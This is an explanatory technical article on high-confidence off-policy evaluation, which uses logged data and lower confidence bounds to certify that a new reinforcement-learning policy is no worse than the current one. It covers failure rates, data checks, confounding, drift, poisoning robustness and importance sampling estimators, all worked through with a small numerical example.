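# High-confidence off-policy evaluation: certifying from logged data that a new policy is no worse than the current one

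## What the certificate promises

High-confidence off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods for judging a new decision rule from records that a different rule produced. The methods compute a lower bound, a number that the new rule's average result very probably reaches or exceeds. A team switches to the new rule only if this bound is at least as high as what the current rule achieves. The methods come from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions made for reward, and they suit work where trying out a bad rule costs money or hurts someone. Steier (2025) says in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that nobody should deploy a treatment rule learned from patient records without quantified confidence that it improves on existing practice.

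### Policies, returns and a small example

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is the log of one complete episode, with its situations, actions and rewards in order. Its return is the sum of those rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two episodes under the same policy will usually have different returns, because the actions and their outcomes are both partly random. The policy's value is its average return over infinitely many episodes, so it can't be observed directly.

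Take a service that makes one decision per episode, between actions A and B. Action A succeeds half the time and action B 70% of the time; a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. With a single decision there is nothing to add up or discount, so the return is just that reward. The logs come from the behaviour policy, the one that was running while the service kept its records, and it picks B in 10% of episodes. The team would like to move to a target policy, the one it has to judge from those records, which picks B in 80% of episodes. The two values are

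- behaviour policy: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52
- target policy: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66

so the target policy really is better, by 0.14. The team does not know this. It has the logs and the two policies' action probabilities, and it has never run the target policy.

A thousand logged episodes would typically include about 900 uses of A with 450 successes, and 100 uses of B with 70 successes. The plain average, 520 successes in 1,000, estimates the value of the current policy. To estimate the value of the target policy, the team has to give the rare B episodes more weight and the common A episodes less, a technique called importance sampling. With these counts, the reweighted average is 0.66, but most of that figure comes from the 100 B episodes. If B had succeeded 60 times instead of 70, the reweighted average would have been 0.58. Since a little bad luck can move the estimate by 0.08,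 when the true gap between the policies is 0.14, the estimate is a poor basis for a decision without a statement of its uncertainty.

The baseline is the value that the target policy must not fall below. It is usually the value of the current policy, here 0.52. A team can set it higher, for example to cover the cost of switching.

### From a lower bound to a promise

A lower confidence bound is a number computed from the data that exceeds the true value with probability at most δ. Suppose a thousand teams each collected their own logs from the same behaviour policy and computed a bound for the target policy with δ = 5%. On average, at most 50 of those bounds would exceed the target policy's true value of 0.66. The bound is one-sided because a bound that is too high can put a bad policy into service, while one that is too low merely leaves the current policy in place.

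Write $\pi$ for the target policy, $V(\pi)$ for its value, $D$ for the logs and $L(D,\delta)$ for the bound. The requirement is then

$$\Pr\big(V(\pi) \ge L(D,\delta)\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Only the logs, and therefore the bound, are random; the policy, its value and δ are fixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas's 2015 dissertation, describes a misreading he met when presenting the work. A researcher computes a 95% lower bound of 0.8 and tells an executive that the new policy will achieve at least 0.8 with probability 95%. This is wrong because, once the logs are collected, the bound and the policy's value are both fixed numbers, so the bound is either correct or incorrect. In the small example, a bound of 0.55 would be correct and a bound of 0.68 would be incorrect, with no probability involved in either case. The 95% describes how often the method produces a correct bound over repeated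 collections of logs. The researcher may make the similar-sounding but weaker claim that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound on the policy's value.

The step from a bound to a decision is short. Call the baseline $V_0$. The procedure returns the target policy if $L(D,\delta) \ge V_0$, and otherwise it returns "no solution found". If the policy is at least as good as the baseline, returning it is no mistake. If its value is below the baseline, then a bound that reaches the baseline must lie above the value, and that happens with probability at most δ. So

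$$\Pr\big(\text{the procedure returns a policy } \pi \text{ with } V(\pi) < V_0\big) \le \delta .$$

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls a learning algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy worse than a baseline is at most δ. The user chooses both the baseline and δ. The argument for the bound assumes that the team fixed the target policy without looking at the data used to compute the bound. A team that searches the logs for a candidate policy therefore has to hold back separate logs for the safety test, the final check against the baseline.

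The bound determines whether the inequality holds exactly or only approximately. An exact bound is valid at every sample size if its assumptions hold, whereas an approximate bound becomes valid only as the sample grows. This is typically because the approximate bound treats an average as if it already followed a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm built on such a bound semi-safe, because its error rate should be near δ but isn't guaranteed to stay below it. Approximate bounds are usually much tighter for the same amount of data, so they are tempting to use.

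### Three failure rates, and power

The δ in the promise is the allowed failure rate. The team chooses it before looking at the results, and 5% is common in this literature.

The same data also give a certified failure rate, which is the smallest δ at which the lower bound still reaches the baseline. Suppose that in the small example the bound is 0.55 at δ = 5% and drops to the baseline, 0.52, at δ = 2%. The certified failure rate is then 2%, and the policy passes at the allowed 5%. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculated this rate for an advertising problem, using a simulator trained on data from a large company's website. The current policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory of 20 decisions. From 2 million logged trajectories they obtained a 95% lower bound of 0.077 for the new policy, so the certified failure rate was only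 a little under 5%. They remarked that so small an improvement might not justify the cost of deployment. With 5 million trajectories the 95% bound rose to 0.0803, while the new policy's true value in the simulator was about 0.086. They also plotted the confidence attached to every possible lower bound, which is a good way to show a decision-maker the whole range of risks. Thomas cautions that the bounds on such a plot do not all hold simultaneously at their stated confidence. The certified rate also does not replace choosing δ in advance, because a team that accepts whatever rate comes out has set no limit on it.

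The observed failure rate is the share of repeated trials in which the procedure accepted a policy that was worse than the baseline. Measuring it requires the policies' true values, so in practice it requires a simulator. In tests by Thomas and colleagues that allowed a 5% failure rate, the observed rate was zero on a small grid-navigation task and on the advertising simulator, and below 0.6% on Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving problem. These results are encouraging but easy to overinterpret. The advertising curves averaged only ten trials. Also, a procedure can fail only when its candidate is worse than the baseline, so a low failure rate may reflect a search that mostly proposed good candidates as much as a sound bound.

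None of these rates measures the procedure's power, which is the probability that it accepts a policy that really is better. A procedure that always returns "no solution found" meets the formal definition of safety because its failure rate is zero, but its power is also zero. Something close to this happens in practice when data are scarce. On Mountain Car, the exact-bound version of the algorithm never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but it reached an optimal one with 5,000. For a fixed method and set of logs, lowering δ lowers the bound and therefore reduces power. Lowering δ without losing power requires more data or a better estimator.

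Experiments should report the probability of returning a harmful policy separately from the probability of returning any new policy, as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) does. The paper plots each probability for a test that adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent. Over 200 trials, the paper's algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more prevalent, and it began to find safe improvements with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm without the safety constraint often returned harmful policies, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

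### What δ does not mean

Even with δ = 5%, far more than 5% of the policies we accept can be bad, because the certificate does not limit that share.

Suppose a team tests 100 candidates over several years, each with fresh logs. Ninety are slightly worse than the baseline and ten are better. The allowed failure rate is 5% and the power is 30%. On average, up to 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 bad policies pass, along with 10 × 0.3 = 3 good ones. Of the 7.5 accepted policies, 60% may be bad, even though every test stayed within its 5% failure rate. If the bad candidates pass at the full 5%, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%.

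With $g$ for the fraction of candidates that are good, the share of bad policies among those accepted can be as high as

$$\frac{(1-g)\,\delta}{(1-g)\,\delta + g \times \text{power}} .$$

δ is only one of three inputs. Raising the power to 80% in the same example brings the share down to 36%. If half the candidates were good, it would be 14% even at a power of 30%. To reach 10% by tightening δ alone, the team would need a δ of about 0.4% with the power still at 30%, and holding the power there while cutting δ that far takes more data. The fraction $g$ appears nowhere in the certificate. It depends on how good the team is at proposing policies, and a team that has no idea of it cannot turn δ into a statement about the policies it has accepted.

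This calculation is pessimistic because it puts all the bad candidates just below the baseline, where a test is most likely to pass them. Policies far below the baseline pass much less often, so the bad policies that pass tend to be only slightly worse than the current one.

Thomas gives an extreme example of the same point, a procedure that is safe but useless. In the small example, no policy can beat 0.7, the value of always choosing B. Suppose the baseline is 0.75 and the procedure ignores the logs, returning an arbitrary policy 5% of the time and "no solution found" otherwise. The probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline is 5%, as promised, but every policy it returns is worse than the baseline. The 95% confidence applies to the procedure as a whole, that it will return either nothing or a policy at least as good as the baseline.

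Steier surveys stronger guarantees of the "probably approximately correct" kind, where with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy's value is within ε of the best possible after a stated number of episodes. With ε = 0.05 that would mean at least 0.65 in the small example, whereas a certificate against the current policy requires only 0.52. Conservative policy iteration, a 2002 algorithm by Kakade and Langford, comes nearer to what practitioners want. If the current policy is far enough from optimal, the algorithm improves it with high probability. But Thomas found that on his grid task the algorithm needed more trajectories to justify one change than his own methods needed to get close to the optimum. He notes that Kakade and Langford never meant the guarantee as a practical recipe. Still, the comparison explains why people use the weaker guarantee, which allows a method to return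 nothing.

### An average, in the world that made the logs

The certificate concerns a policy's value, which is an average. The target policy in the small example is correctly certified, yet it still fails in 34% of episodes. A higher average can also leave some users worse off. Suppose a different service has two equally large groups of users, whose success rates under the current policy are 0.50 and 0.54. A new policy that changes these rates to 0.90 and 0.40 raises the average from 0.52 to 0.65, so it meets the certificate's standard even though the second group is clearly worse off. A team that wants to guard against this has to include it in the quantity it bounds. The 2019 framework of Thomas and colleagues lets the user supply a measure of undesirable behaviour, $g(\pi)$ (unrelated to the fraction above), and requires the algorithm to keep $g$ at or below zero with probability at least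 1 − δ. Setting $g(\pi) = V_0 - V(\pi)$ gives the promise described here. In the insulin study, the measure was the increase in low blood sugar, which was also an average, taken over days.

The value is also defined for the conditions that produced the logs. If users or competitors change after the logging ends, the inequality may no longer hold for the deployed policy. Thomas and colleagues say that their guarantees become approximate in that case, and that advertising firms commonly retrain their policies every day because of such drift.

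### Where the task came from

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, defined behaviour and target policies in the sense used here and adapted importance sampling, an older statistical technique, to episodes with many decisions. They established which of their estimators were biased and which converged to the right answer, but they gave no confidence bounds. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) gave 95% intervals in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, which studied advertising on Bing. They randomised the score that an advertisement needed for a prominent place on the results pages, logged 22 million pages over five weeks, and reweighted them to estimate what other settings would have done. The estimates closely matched the results from a second slice of traffic that ran with thresholds about 18% lower. Their intervals also separated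 the uncertainty due to too few pages, which shrinks with more logging, from the uncertainty due to settings that the experiment had hardly explored, which does not. The method was approximate, however. They set the cap on each page's weight after seeing the data, and acknowledged that the theory requires setting it beforehand. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh gave the task its present form in two 2015 papers. They derived an exact lower bound for trajectories of many decisions, drawn from one or several behaviour policies, in the evaluation paper, and used it in the improvement paper to build the procedure that either accepts a new policy or returns nothing.

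## Checking whether the logs can support a certificate

Every lower bound rests on assumptions about the logs that can't be checked from the bound itself. The team must know how likely each logged action was, and the behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. Trajectories must be independent, with returns inside known limits. No unrecorded factor may have influenced both the actions and the outcomes, and the future must resemble the past. Violations that lower the bound only reduce statistical power, but those that raise it let worse policies pass more often than δ allows. More data rarely helps, because a larger sample mostly brings the bound closer to the wrong value.

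### Recorded action probabilities

An importance weight is the probability of the logged actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. In the small example, a B episode has weight 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 and an A episode has weight 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22. The denominator has to be the probability that applied when the decision was made, so a log that stores the configured probability is wrong whenever a fallback rule overrode the configuration.

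If the logged probabilities are correct, the weights average 1 in the long run (here 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 8), so the average weight is an easy way to check them. Suppose the logged probability of B is 10%, but a fallback rule had raised the real figure to 12%. A thousand episodes would then contain about 120 uses of B, the average weight would be 1.16, and the reweighted average return would be 0.77 instead of 0.66. If the real figure were 8%, the estimate would be 0.55. The bound is therefore too high when the log understates the probability of the actions the target policy favours, and too low when the log overstates it.

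The test is weak in small samples. Even if the true rate of B were 10%, about one log in fifty would contain 120 or more uses of it. With 1,200 uses in 10,000 episodes, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A few very large weights also make the average unreliable, which is one reason to also check the effective sample size.

### Probabilities estimated from the logs

If people made the decisions, or the system logged its actions but not their probabilities, the team has to estimate those probabilities with a model of the behaviour policy and use them as the denominators of the importance weights. This makes the bound approximate, because the proof of an exact bound requires weighted returns that are independent of one another and average no more than the target policy's value. The estimated probabilities are slightly wrong, which can shift the average up or down. If the team fits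 the model to the same logs, each episode also affects the weights of all the others, so the weighted returns are no longer independent. Fitting the model to separate logs removes this dependence but not the error in the probabilities. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues warn in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) that estimated action probabilities may make a safety test accept worse policies more often.

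Estimated probabilities often give a more accurate estimate than the true ones. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found this when the model was fitted to the same data that was then reweighted. Fitting it to a separate data set did less well. In the small example, suppose the true probability of B is 10% but B happened to come up 120 times, with the usual success rates. The true weight of 8 gives an estimate of 0.77. The estimated probability is 12%, which lowers the weight to 6.67 and brings the estimate back to 0.66. Using the fitted probability corrects for chance variation in how often B came up, but not in how often B succeeded.

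Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, show that the estimated weights act like a doubly robust correction, as if the team had added a fitted value model. They also work out the price. For ordinary importance sampling, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{\text{variance term}}{n} + O\!\left(\frac{(k+1)\,C^{2T}R_{\max}^2}{n^{3/2}\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

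where $n$ is the number of trajectories, $k$ the number of earlier steps that the fitted model looks back on, $T$ the last time step, $C$ a limit on the probability ratio at one step, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\varepsilon$ the smallest action probability. A longer look back never increases the variance term, even if the real behaviour policy ignored history. The second term covers the bias. It shrinks faster with $n$, but it grows exponentially with the length of the episode: for $C = 2$ and $T = 20$ the factor $C^{2T}$ is about a trillion. This is only an upper limit, so the actual bias may be far smaller. In simulations of CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, Zhou and colleagues saw the predicted pattern of lower error in large samples together with more bias.

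Estimating the logging probabilities also makes the check on the average weight useless. In the example, the fitted weights average exactly 1 whatever the counts are, so the check could not detect a fallback rule or an unlucky sample. A team with trustworthy recorded probabilities should use them for an exact bound and keep the estimated ones for approximate work.

### Actions that the behaviour policy never took

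Importance sampling can't evaluate an action that had no chance of appearing in the logs, so every action the target policy might take must have had some chance of appearing there. This condition is called support. Violating it produces no error message because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, an action with probability zero never appears in the logs, so its zero never appears in a denominator. The team therefore has to compare the two policies directly, situation by situation. If the team can't access the behaviour policy, the main sign of a violation is an average weight below 1.

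Thomas and colleagues show in an appendix that their bound survives such gaps. Write $p_\pi(\tau)$ and $p_b(\tau)$ for the probabilities of a trajectory $\tau$ under the target and behaviour policies, and $R(\tau)$ for its return. Only trajectories with $p_b(\tau) > 0$ can enter the logs, so the importance sampling average has the expected value

$$\sum_{p_b(\tau)>0} p_b(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\,R(\tau) \;=\; V(\pi) \;-\! \sum_{p_b(\tau)=0} p_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

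The subtracted sum covers what the target policy might do but the behaviour policy never did. If no return is negative, that sum can't be negative either, so the average is either right or too low. A lower bound on the average is therefore also a lower bound on the target policy's value.

We can add to the small example an action C that the behaviour policy never takes. Suppose the target policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 10%, 80% and 10%. If C succeeds 40% of the time, the target policy's value is 0.05 + 0.56 + 0.04 = 0.65. The importance sampling average tends to 0.61. This underestimates the value, so the error is on the safe side.

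When rewards can be negative, the same gap can let a worse policy pass. Suppose C sometimes causes a serious failure, so that its average reward is −2. The policy's value is now 0.61 − 0.20 = 0.41, well below the baseline of 0.52. The logs never include C, so the average still tends to 0.61, and with enough data the policy is almost certain to pass.

The team can fix this by making the returns non-negative first. Thomas and colleagues subtract the lowest possible return from each return and divide by the range. If no return can fall below −5, the team adds 5 to each return, computes the bound and subtracts 5 from the result. The average, shifted back in the same way, then tends to 0.61 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.11. In effect, the shift assigns the worst possible return to everything the logs can't cover. This is safe, but it makes a certificate harder to get, even when there is no gap. In the original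 two-action example, adding 5 to every return makes the weighted returns more than six times as variable.

Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, lacks this protection even when all returns are non-negative. With the harmless version of C, it tends to 0.61 / 0.9 = 0.68, above the true 0.65, because it in effect gives C the average value of A and B. For future logs, the simplest precaution is to use a behaviour policy that gives every action at least a small minimum probability.

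### Returns with known limits

The shift works only if −5 is the lowest possible return. If the true minimum is −50, the gap can again push the bound too high. Some bounds also use an upper limit to set their margin of error, and if that limit is too low, the margin is too narrow.

Limits on the return should come from the definition of the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 20 steps, the return can't exceed (1 − 0.9²⁰) / (1 − 0.9), or about 8.8. A logged return outside the limits shows that they are wrong, but they may be wrong even if every logged return falls within them, since a small sample may contain none of the rare harms. Teams sometimes impose limits by clipping the returns. Clipping high returns lowers the average, which is safe for a lower bound, but clipping large losses raises it, and the certificate then ignores the part of each loss beyond the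 limit.

### Independent trajectories

Dependence between episodes makes the margin of error too small, even if it doesn't shift the estimate, so the bound is too high more often than the permitted rate δ. Suppose the 1,000 episodes come from 100 users with ten each, and each user's episodes have almost the same outcome. The logs then hold about as much information as 100 independent episodes, and the true standard error is about 3.2 times the one the team computes. An approximate bound with a nominal failure rate of 5% would be too high about 30% of the time.

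To check for this, the team can group the weighted returns by user, day or device and see whether the group averages vary more than they would if the episodes were independent. If they do, the team can average each user's weighted returns and apply the bound to those 100 averages. Duplicated log entries cause the same problem. Only some bounds allow logs from several behaviour policies. Thomas and colleagues note that Anderson's inequality, one of the older bounds they tested, also requires identically distributed returns, so it applies only to logs from one behaviour policy.

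### A few false records

Logs also contain errors, such as a misread note or a faulty sensor. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked how many false trajectories it takes to make a worse policy pass a safety test. ("Seldonian" is their term for algorithms with the kind of guarantee described here.) They assume an attacker who knows the logs, both policies, δ and the method, and who can add $k$ fabricated trajectories. A test is secure with constant α if, whatever the attacker adds, a worse policy has a probability below δ of passing when the baseline is raised by α. A smaller α means a more robust test.

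The best attack is to add $k$ copies of the trajectory with the largest importance weight, $w_{\max}$, and the largest return, which they scale to 1. For ordinary importance sampling with Hoeffding's inequality, a simple exact bound, this raises the lower bound by at most

$$w_{\max}\left(\frac{k}{n+k} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}\right).$$

In the small example, the largest weight is 8. With 1,000 episodes and δ = 5%, 18 fabricated successes for B can raise the bound by 0.14, as much as the gap between the two policies. Long episodes are far more vulnerable to such fabrication because the weights multiply. A ratio of 8 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about 10¹⁸.

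Ozisik and Thomas tried the attack on a 3 × 3 grid-navigation task and on a diabetes simulator, with 1,500 genuine trajectories each. The new policies were worse than the current ones, with values of 0.728 against 0.797 on the grid and 0.145 against 0.218 in the simulator. With ordinary importance sampling, the average bound crossed the baseline after 49 false trajectories in both domains, about 3% of the data. With weighted importance sampling, one was enough. The test almost never passed the worse policy before the crossing and almost always passed it afterwards. Weighted importance sampling is more accurate on clean data, so its bound starts closer to the baseline, and they caution against concluding that it is inherently more fragile.

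Panacea, a more robust variant, caps the importance weights. The user sets the cap by specifying how many trajectories may be false and what α is tolerable. With ordinary importance sampling and α = 0.1, the bad policy never passed in either domain, even with up to about 150 false trajectories. At α = 5 the cap was so loose that 49 or 50 were again enough for it to pass. With weighted importance sampling and α = 0.01, it took 65 in the diabetes simulator. The results at α = 0.1 are better than the formal guarantee, since 0.1 is larger than the gap between the policies. A team relying on the guarantee alone would have to raise its baseline by α. Capping also lowers the bound for good policies, so the current policy stays in place more often.

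This is a worst case. Ordinary errors do much less harm unless they affect a trajectory with a large weight, so the team can focus its checks on those trajectories. In the small example, someone could check all 70 successes of B by hand.

### Hidden causes of action and outcome

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the reward. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible, and addresses the harder case where the policy will also run in a different setting from the one that produced the logs.

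Suppose that staff choose between A and B by judgement. Half the users are easy cases, who succeed 75% of the time whichever action they get, and the other half are hard cases, who succeed 25% of the time. Staff choose B for 18% of the easy cases and 2% of the hard ones, and nobody records which cases are easy. In the logs, B appears in 10% of episodes and has a 70% success rate, while A has a 48% success rate. The reweighted estimate is 0.66, as in the original example, but the choice of action has no effect on success, so the true value of the target policy is 0.50. If the 18% and 2% were swapped, the estimate would be 0.34. The direction of the error depends on whether staff choose B more often for easy or hard cases, which can't be determined from these logs.

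Randomisation by the system itself is the most reliable protection against information missing from the log. If the software chose the action at random and stored the probability it used, that probability already reflects whatever information the software used to choose. Dividing by the true 18% or 2% therefore gives the right average, even if the log omits the type of user. A small randomised slice of traffic can be used to check the rest.

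Where people made the choices, the team can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the verdict. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that the hidden factor changes the odds of an action by at most a factor Γ in either direction. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to learn policies. For a given Γ, the team computes the lowest value compatible with the logs. In the original example, this means giving the failures of B as much extra weight as Γ allows. The estimate of 0.66 falls to 0.55 at Γ = 1.5 and to 0.44 at Γ = 2, and it equals the baseline at about Γ = 1.6. A hidden factor that multiplied the odds of choosing B by about 1.6 could therefore account for the entire apparent improvement, even before allowing for sampling error. The paper derives formulas for the worst-case value and worst-case improvement,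 but their guarantees hold only as the sample grows.

Steier treats a narrow range of possible values as a sign that the estimate is trustworthy, and a wide one as a reason to collect more data. This interpretation is sound only if Γ is large enough, and Γ must be chosen using knowledge of how people made the decisions.

According to *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), even slight confounding at every decision can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If the weight is 10% too large at each of 20 steps, the product is 6.7 times too large. The paper's bounds therefore cover the case where a hidden factor affects only one decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes later methods that allow confounding of up to a factor Γ at every decision and subtract a worst-case penalty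 at each step.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids Γ by using known limits on the rewards to find the worst environment that could have produced the logs. For a single decision, this would mean assuming that every user who received A would have failed with B, and vice versa. In the small example, this gives a lower limit of 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.15, which is safe but too far below the baseline of 0.52 to certify the new policy.

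*Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to an exact certificate here. Its guarantees hold at finite sample sizes for a stated range of errors in the model of the past policy, including errors due to hidden confounders. They cover the whole distribution of losses, limiting how often a loss exceeds a given size, but they don't directly bound the average loss.

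### A future unlike the past

Suppose that B's success rate fell steadily from 90% to 50% during the logging period. B still succeeded 70% of the time overall, and the estimate is unchanged at 0.66, but the target policy was worth only 0.50 on the last day. If B had been improving instead, the bound would have been too low. The obvious check is to recompute the estimate for each week of logs, though the weekly estimates will be noisy.

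Assuming that the world changes only slowly doesn't help much by itself. Chandak and colleagues prove that with rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities can move a policy's value by almost 10, on a scale that ends at 100, from one episode to the next. They assume instead that each policy's average return follows a smooth trend, and their test, SPIN, forecasts it:

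1. For each past episode, estimate by importance sampling what the policy would have earned.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates over time and extend it to the future episode of interest.
3. Flip the signs of the curve's errors at random, refit, and repeat many times, which shows how uncertain the forecast is (the "wild bootstrap").
4. Compute a lower bound for the new policy and an upper bound for the current one, each with a failure rate of δ/2, and switch only if the lower bound is higher.

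The current policy needs its own bound because its future value is also uncertain. Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with a similar safety test that ignores drift, using a simulated recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons. The allowed failure rate was 5%, and the observed rates were as follows:

| Test | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
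| Ignores drift | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |

Slow drift harmed the ordinary test most. Fast drift makes the returns so variable that the bound is loose and the current policy stays in place. Under slow drift the bound is tight but wrong, so a team can't dismiss the problem because its environment changes gradually. When nothing changed, SPIN's average improvement over the current policy was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test. Under slow drift, SPIN averaged 0.28 and the ordinary test 0.12.

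SPIN's bounds are approximate, and its failure rate slightly exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds. It also reuses test data in later tests, which breaks independence, although the resulting error was small in these simulations. SPIN does not cover sudden breaks, or changes that the policy itself causes, such as users tiring of its recommendations. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) reviews methods for both cases. It also warns that using only recent logs, a common shortcut, gives a heavily biased estimate of a policy's value in the distant future. In the example, logs from the last week alone would put B's success rate near 50%, but if the decline continued, that estimate would soon be too high as well.

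## Estimating the new policy's value by importance sampling

Once the logs pass these checks, the team can compute the estimate. Variants of importance sampling differ in which weight they apply to each reward and in what they divide by.

### One trajectory at a time

A trajectory $\tau$ has situations $s_t$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$ for steps 1 to $T$. Its probability is a long product: the chance of the first situation, then at every step the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of what followed. The environment's factors are the same whichever policy is running, so they cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. With $b$ for the behaviour policy, this leaves

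$$w(\tau)=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The team therefore needs no model of the environment, only the two policies' action probabilities. (Where Thomas states this result, his dissertation has the target policy both above and below the line. His proof has the behaviour policy below, which is correct.)

The ordinary importance sampling (IS) estimate from one trajectory is $w(\tau)R(\tau)$. Under the support condition, the estimate is unbiased:

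$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[w(\tau)R(\tau)\big]=\sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau)=V(\pi).$$

The average over $n$ trajectories is unbiased too, and it converges to $V(\pi)$ as $n$ grows.

Being right on average over many possible logs does not make the estimate from any one log accurate. In the small example, an episode contributes 0 if it fails, 0.222 if A succeeds and 8 if B succeeds. The mean of these contributions is 0.66 and their standard deviation is

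$$\sqrt{0.45\times 0.222^2+0.07\times 8^2-0.66^2}\approx 2.02 .$$

If the team could run the target policy directly, the standard deviation of the reward would be only 0.47, and 1,000 episodes would give a standard error of 0.015. The standard error from 1,000 logged episodes is 0.064, which makes the variance about 18 times larger. The 1,000 logged episodes therefore estimate the target policy's value about as precisely as 55 episodes of running it would.

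The errors are also lopsided. Thomas took 500,000 trajectories of up to 100 steps from a policy that moved at random on a small grid, and used them to evaluate a better policy, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimals, but about 70% of them were close to zero and the largest was 68. An estimate from a few trajectories will therefore usually be too low and occasionally much too high. The low estimates reduce the power to certify a better policy, and a lower bound has to guard against the rare high ones.

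### A separate weight for each reward

Ordinary IS multiplies every reward by the weight of the whole trajectory, including the ratios for actions taken after the reward arrived. Those later actions can't have influenced it. Given everything up to step $t$, the later ratios average 1, so they add noise and nothing else. Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) leaves them out. With $w_{1:t}$ for the product of the first $t$ ratios and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, the estimate from one trajectory is

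$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,w_{1:t}\,r_t ,$$

which is also unbiased. If there is only one decision, or the only reward comes at the end, PDIS and IS are identical.

PDIS is awkward to use for a lower bound because most exact bounds depend on the lowest value an estimate could take, and a single negative reward with a huge weight can make a PDIS estimate hugely negative. On Thomas's grid, the lowest possible PDIS estimate was about −10⁵⁸, although the actual estimates all lay between 0.8 and 1.6. His remedy, normalised PDIS, applies the shift already described for negative returns to each reward separately before weighting. The estimate then can't fall below zero, and it remains unbiased.

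This loses much of the gain when most of the return comes at the end of the episode. On the grid, the normalised estimates ranged from 0.01 to 60, nearly as widely as the IS estimates, and their mean squared error was about 28% lower. For a different pair of policies, which collected rewards steadily throughout the episode, the IS error averaged 15 times that of normalised PDIS.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

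Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the total weight instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)} .$$

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes, so its estimate is a weighted average of the logged returns and can't leave their range. In the log where B happened to come up 120 times, the ordinary importance sampling (IS) estimate was 0.77. Dividing by the total weight, 1,156, brings it back to 0.67. In the small example, the variance of WIS is about a third that of IS for large samples, and the standard error at 1,000 episodes falls from 0.064 to 0.037.

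Per-step WIS applies the same idea to each reward separately:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{\sum_{i} w_{1:t}^{(i)}\,r_t^{(i)}}{\sum_{i} w_{1:t}^{(i)}} .$$

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this estimator as the most practical in the family when the aim is a single best guess. Its denominator must be computed separately at each step. An earlier version by Precup divided only once, by the discounted sum of the weights over all steps, and Thomas shows that this version converges to the wrong value. For example, if the two policies are identical and there is no discounting, it gives the average return divided by the number of steps.

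The drawback of WIS is bias. With one trajectory, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving that trajectory's return. The behaviour policy produced the trajectory, so the estimate's expected value is the behaviour policy's value, however different the target policy is. As trajectories accumulate, the expected value moves towards the target policy's value. In the small example, it is 0.52 with one episode, 0.61 with ten, and within 0.01 of the true 0.66 with a hundred.

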